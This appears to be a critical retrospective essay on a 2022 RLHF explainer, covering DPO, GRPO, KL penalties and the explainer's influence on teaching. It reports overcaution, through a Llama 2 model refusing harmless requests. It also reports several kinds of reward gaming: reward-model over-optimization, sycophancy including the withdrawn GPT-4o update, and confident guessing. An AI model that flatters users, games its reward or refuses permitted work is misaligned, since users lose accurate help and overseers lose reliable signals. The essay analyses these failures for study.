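$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

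The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its score. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and nobody can compute it, because that would mean adding up every possible answer. But the equation can also run backwards, from policy to score:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

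The loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, and both answers have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

(Most papers write $\beta$ for $\lambda$.) At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. With $\lambda = 0.1$, if training brings the chosen answer's log ratio to 2 and the rejected one's to $-3$, the loss falls to 0.47.

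However, the loss would be the same at $-5$ and $-10$, so DPO can lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely than it was. One remedy Lambert describes is to add an ordinary next-token loss on the chosen answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues more generally that the two methods match only under an implicit assumption in the derivation. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF, points out that DPO still depends on human preference data and so has the problems that come with it.

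DPO avoids the reward-model scoring discussed in the post, and it also avoids generating answers during training. Scoring a finished 500-token answer takes one pass through the reward model, while generating it takes 500 sequential steps through the policy, so generation is usually the slowest part of PPO. The drawback of skipping it is that the policy never gets feedback on its own current mistakes. DPO became popular anyway, especially with open projects. Meta used it for Llama 3, and Tülu 3 used it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

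That last stage used sampling again. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers to a mathematics problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are $+1$, $-1$, $-1$ and $+1$. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

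With verifiable rewards, scoring can require no more than comparing a number with the known solution. *A Comedy of Estimators* calls this kind of training the dominant way to improve reasoning and describes GRPO and its relatives as the most widely used algorithms for it.

GRPO has its own KL problem because it puts the penalty in the loss, in a form that Liu and colleagues show is only an approximation. On the third token of the worked example, the correct pull back towards the reference model is $\log 4 = 1.39$, but GRPO's is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. For a token the policy has made a hundred times less likely than the reference model does, the correct figure is $-4.6$ and GRPO's is $-99$. GRPO therefore corrects too weakly when the policy makes a token more likely than the reference model does, and can correct far too strongly when the policy makes it less likely. The problem is less serious in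 practice than these figures suggest. The runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* that used GRPO's form of the penalty stayed stable, though the correct gradient gave better models.

Some developers have removed the penalty. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, omits it, and the RLHF Book shows a healthy training run with $\lambda = 0$. Removing it makes sense when a program checks the answers, since gibberish would fail the check. It makes less sense with a learned reward model, and Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty. The question isn't settled even for checkable problems. Liu and colleagues point to ProRL, which used the penalty to keep long training runs stable and reset the reference model from time to time.

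Of the post's open questions, exploration has seen the least progress. A policy can learn only from answers it tries, and reinforcement learning tends to make it try fewer kinds of answer as training goes on. Clipping contributes to this. With a limit of 0.2, the training objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012 on one batch, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 to give rare tokens more room. This helps, but it only adjusts a setting, and there is still no good general account of how much a language model should explore.

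### What the list of open problems underplays

The first limitation the post lists is that models can still produce harmful or false text "without any uncertainty". This is still true four years later, and there is some evidence that RLHF contributes to it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured calibration, meaning whether answers the model rates as 80% likely to be correct are right 80% of the time. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. Checkable rewards do not remove the problem. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, which is more than the model gets for admitting it doesn't know. Developers can choose to change this by penalizing wrong answers.

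Over-optimization gets one sentence in the post, about gibberish, and an entry in the reading list. It deserved a section. The entry is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, who had to get around the cost of asking people to judge every stage of training. They let a large reward model play the part of the human, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose, flattened and then fell, and for reinforcement learning it followed

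$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score available at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. The authors cautioned that this result might depend on their settings, but it is an awkward one for a reader who has learned from the post that the penalty is what prevents the policy from fooling the reward model.

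Gibberish is also a misleading example because anyone can see that something has gone wrong. The penalty catches strange text, but it can miss a policy that learns to flatter. A flattering answer is fluent and fairly likely under the reference model, so its log ratios might sum to only 5. If the reward model scores it 3.0, its total in the earlier example is $3.0 - 0.5 = 2.5$, well above the honest answer's 1.79.

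*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of behaviour in five commercial assistants. It also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model praised and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had launched the update although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Automatic tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the update.

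Lambert later wrote about such failures himself in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), a paper with Roberto Calandra. They discuss what people loosely called "too much RLHF", such as a Llama 2 chat model that refused harmless requests on safety grounds. They trace it to a mismatch among three things that developers treat as one and that can each look fine separately: what the reward model learns, what the policy optimizes and what the final evaluation measures.

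The broadest criticism came from Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They separate problems that better RLHF could solve from fundamental ones that it could not fully solve. Many of the problems in the post are solvable, including careless annotators and unstable training. Examples of fundamental problems are that people cannot reliably judge work on difficult tasks, that a single reward function cannot represent a society whose members disagree, and that optimizing an imperfect measure leads to exploiting its imperfections.

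Defenders of the method can fairly reply that a "fundamental" problem can still be reduced. Gao and colleagues' own results show over-optimization shrinking as reward models improve. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model before the policy has exploited it too far. The post treats this step as optional, although *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* already did it in 2019. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before release and let such concerns block a launch. These measures work when somebody can recognize a bad answer once they look for it. They help much less when the annotator cannot find the flaw in a long proof or a large program. In those cases, Casper and his co-authors seem to me to have the stronger case that the remedy has to include another check on the answer, such as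 a proof checker, a test suite or a second model that helps the annotator look.

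## Who used the explainer, and what they took from it

The mistakes in the Hugging Face post matter more if many people learned from it, but it is hard to say how many did. There seem to be no dated figures for its readers or academic citations, or for views of the live lecture Lambert gave on 13 December 2022. The post never became a research paper, although it ends with a citation for academic work to use. The evidence for its influence comes from a handful of courses, reference works and writers that used it.

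Anyone who repeats several of the explainer's distinctive features probably got them from it, directly or at second hand. Lambert and his co-authors count pretraining as the first step and treat supervised fine-tuning as optional. They explain the KL penalty as a guard against gibberish, whereas the InstructGPT paper refers to over-optimization. They bring in Elo ratings, and they wrongly say that the extra gradients in InstructGPT's training came from annotators' text. Teaching RLHF in three steps doesn't show that someone read the explainer, because the InstructGPT paper also has three steps and a diagram of them.

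### A Stanford lecture

On the second slide of *Learning from Human Feedback*, a lecture for Stanford's course on human-centered language processing, Diyi Yang credits Lambert, with a link to the post's reading list, and a lecture from another Stanford course. Her "Modern RLHF Overview" consists of pretraining, reward model training and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. She lists paying people to write example answers as an "optional step" within pretraining and marks it with three dollar signs. She includes the KL penalty to stop the model from fooling the reward model with gibberish.

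Yang probably got much of this from Lambert's talks as well as the post. Lambert's slides of 9 March 2023 explain the penalty in almost the same words and use the same example, in which a model summarizes someone's doubts about starting a doctorate in computer science. Yang's range of 10 to 280 billion parameters for industry models isn't in those slides, but Lambert had given it in the December lecture.

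The post's mistake about InstructGPT's extra gradients seems to have spread the same way. Both sets of slides say that, for InstructGPT, humans wrote the initial training text and OpenAI then trained the policy "to match this". Another of Lambert's slides presents this as an extra term in the reward. The mistake did little harm, since the claim is one line on a slide about variations between companies, but a student could not have found it by checking the lecture against the post.

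The text of Yang's slides doesn't mention Elo. She argues for pairwise comparisons on the grounds that human ratings are noisy and miscalibrated, and cites two studies from 2015 and 2018. The post makes the same argument without a citation.

The class notes contain a new misunderstanding. In *Learning from Human Feedback*, her notes on the lecture of 17 April, Anna-Julia Storch (2023) describes a "basic" RLHF and a "modern" one that works slightly differently. In the basic version, people compare summaries, a reward model learns from their choices, and PPO trains the policy. The modern version consists of pretraining, reward model training and reinforcement learning. Both describe the same method. The first list follows OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization and starts with the comparisons, while Lambert's starts one stage earlier, with pretraining, and includes the comparisons in reward model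 training. The mistake was easy to make because Yang's slides had presented OpenAI's work as history and Lambert's version as modern. A teacher who uses both diagrams should tell students that only the division into steps has changed.

### Wikipedia, BlueDot and readers in Chinese

Wikipedia's article on RLHF cites the post in four places. The reference has a retrieval date of 4 March 2023, so an editor probably added it around then. The passages cover optimizing against a reward model with PPO, the origins of the method, scoring outputs with Elo, and the danger that partial feedback will make a model favor some groups over others. The post only weakly supports the last of these. Lambert and his co-authors warn that annotators disagree and that results depend on annotation quality, but they don't discuss which groups might lose out.

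The misleading Elo passage is still in the article, above the correct loss function for a reward model. Elsewhere the editors relied on the research papers. The article describes supervised fine-tuning as the first step in training the policy and correctly gives pretraining data as the source of InstructGPT's extra text, and neither point could have come from the post.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, uses the post as one of four main resources in a unit called *Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback*. The others are a piece about an early GPT-2 experiment that went wrong, the Constitutional AI paper, and a paper by Casper, Davies and colleagues on the limitations of RLHF. Together, the four should take 2 hours and 20 minutes. On 19 July 2024, BlueDot released a 22-minute audio reading of the post. In the introduction, BlueDot asks listeners to work out which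 parts of the procedure correspond to the "values coach" and the "coherence coach" in an earlier video. The values coach is the reward model, and the coherence coach is the reference model, acting through the KL penalty.

This is a sensible way to use the post, because the video gives the intuition, the post explains the procedure, and the Casper paper discusses limitations that the post covers only briefly. The reading on DPO is optional, though, so a student who does only the main reading could conclude that training on preferences always requires a separate reward model and PPO.

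Two Chinese-language sources from 2024 combine the post with other material. *The Basic Knowledge of RLHF (Reinforce Learning with Human Feedback)* (2024), a set of notes from April, lists the post first among its references, ahead of a source on PPO and two coding tutorials. The notes include PPO's clipped objective, which the post omits. 51CTO's *从零实现大模型-RLHF* (2024) (roughly, "Building a large model from scratch: RLHF"), from June, includes a Chinese version of the post's opening paragraph. Earlier articles in the same series covered training a GPT-2 model to follow instructions, so readers learned about supervised fine-tuning before RLHF.

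### Other explainers

TechTalks published a competing explainer within weeks of the post, on 16 January 2023, and Chip Huyen published a longer one in May. Huyen divides the process into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, with the reward model and PPO as two parts of the last phase. She writes that a developer can skip any phase but that all three together work best in practice. After explaining each phase in words, she gives the typical amount of data and the formula, including the reward model's loss, which Lambert and his co-authors leave out. She also gives the correct source for the extra text in InstructGPT's objective.

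Her explanation of the KL penalty is better too. A prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, and the reward model was trained on almost none of them, so it will score some of the others far too high. The penalty keeps training from pushing the policy toward those answers. This explanation applies to fluent answers with mistaken scores as well as to strings of nonsense.

Huyen also discusses hallucination, in which a model makes things up. The Hugging Face post mentions this only as factually inaccurate text. She describes one hypothesis that supervised fine-tuning contributes to the problem. If a contractor writes an answer using facts the model never learned, training on that answer teaches the model to make up facts. Reinforcement learning could then help by penalizing invented facts. But Huyen points out that in OpenAI's results, InstructGPT hallucinated more after RLHF than after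 supervised fine-tuning alone, even though people preferred the RLHF version's answers overall.

Some later teaching seems to draw on Huyen's explainer rather than Lambert's. Justin Cho's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*, notes for a University of Southern California course dated 16 October 2023, opens with the same cartoon she uses, of a many-limbed monster wearing a smiley face, and describes language tasks as "completion" in wording close to hers. Others worked from newer models. *LLM Training*, an article in the newsletter Ahead of AI, compares OpenAI's procedure for ChatGPT with Meta's for Llama 2.

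Huyen's is the better first explanation of how the training works for a reader who can follow a short formula, but the post has a better reading list and more on what researchers hadn't yet tried. The reading list may be the part that people reused most. Yang's credit and Lambert's slides of March 2023 both link directly to it. Lambert also copied much of it into Interconnects' *RLHF learning resources in 2024*, where he says he "learned the topic with" the post and calls it "still a good introduction".

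### The software

The section on open-source tools has aged faster than the explanation. Lambert and his co-authors trace the software back to code that OpenAI released in 2019, written in TensorFlow, a Google library for machine learning. They then recommend three newer libraries for PyTorch, the main alternative to TensorFlow:

| Library | What it was for in 2022 | Lambert's advice in early 2024 |
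|---|---|---|
| TRL | PPO on models from Hugging Face's own platform | Usually the quickest to add new algorithms; many examples run on one graphics processor |
| TRLX | PPO and ILQL on larger models, up to about 33 billion parameters, with 200 billion planned | "Kind of no longer supported", but useful for its detailed logs of PPO at scale |
| RL4LMs | Comparing algorithms, reward functions and metrics; its developers had run about 2,000 experiments | Not on his list |

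The post called TRLX production-ready, but a reader who followed that advice would have needed to switch libraries within about a year. TRL lasted longer, but *A Comedy of Estimators* reported in 2025 that its KL gradients were incorrect, which is a reason to check how a library handles the KL penalty as well as when it was last released.

Lambert's 2024 list adds the Alignment Handbook, which he thought was probably the cleanest starting point for a researcher, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed Chat, which organizes the same training differently. He discloses that he worked on both the Handbook and TRL.

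### Lambert's tutorial, book and course

Lambert kept teaching the subject, and in July 2023 gave a tutorial with Dmitry Ustalov at ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Lambert covered the method, and Ustalov spent an hour on collecting data, which the post covers in a few paragraphs. Ustalov recalls that the whole room raised their hands when he asked who wanted to do RLHF, but only five or ten people did when he asked who wanted to annotate the data.

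In his January 2024 list, Lambert complained that there was little to help people go deeper except "often confusing research papers". He bought the domain name for his book that May, according to the book's changelog, and finished a first complete version in April 2025. Manning published the print edition in July 2026, and the accompanying lecture course was complete in August. The book and course can't simply be credited to the post. In a lecture transcript on FindTube, Lambert says he got excited about RLHF because people linked it to ChatGPT's success, which would have been true without the post.

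Lambert's history of the field still resembles the post's reading list. In the first lecture of his 2026 course, he goes from TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions, through Atari games to OpenAI's, DeepMind's and Anthropic's work on language models. Every paper in that sequence is on the 2022 list. His explanation of the method has changed much more. He now shows InstructGPT's diagram and gives the formula for each of its three steps. He no longer needs gibberish to explain over-optimization, because he has four examples that are more realistic: a rising reward-model score while quality falls, answers that are too long, flattery, and refusals of harmless requests such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer. He still calls the KL penalty the main defense, though OpenAI's experiments on over-optimization don't support that much confidence.

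The print edition has 312 pages and seventeen short chapters, according to Lambert's page at Manning. Much of the extra length goes to methods that the post doesn't mention. The simplest is rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2 and DeepSeek for its reasoning model R1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the best one and uses it for ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

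$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_1, \dots, y_N} r_\theta(x, y_i).$$

If one in five of the policy's answers to a prompt is good, the chance that at least one of ten independent samples is good is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. If the reward model picks out a good one, the developer gets a good training example most of the time from a policy that is usually wrong, with no value model and no clipping. But the method still depends on the reward model's scores, and if the reward model gives flattering answers higher scores, it will pick the most flattering of the ten.

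The book also covers DPO and its relatives, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's predictions for them. Later chapters cover synthetic data, evaluation, tool use, and training a model's character. In 2022, the post could present RLHF as nearly all of a language model's training after pretraining. In his course, Lambert describes 2023 as a year of simple supervised fine-tuning and attempts to reproduce RLHF, 2024 as the year of DPO, 2025 as the year of verifiable rewards, and 2026 as the year of training agents that act over many turns.

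The book is also easier to check than the post because its website has a dated changelog and a list of corrections to the print edition. Some of those corrections went into the first reprint in October 2026. Readers have made two unofficial translations into Chinese. Lambert is considering a second edition in a few years and would like to rebrand it as a book about post-training instead of RLHF.
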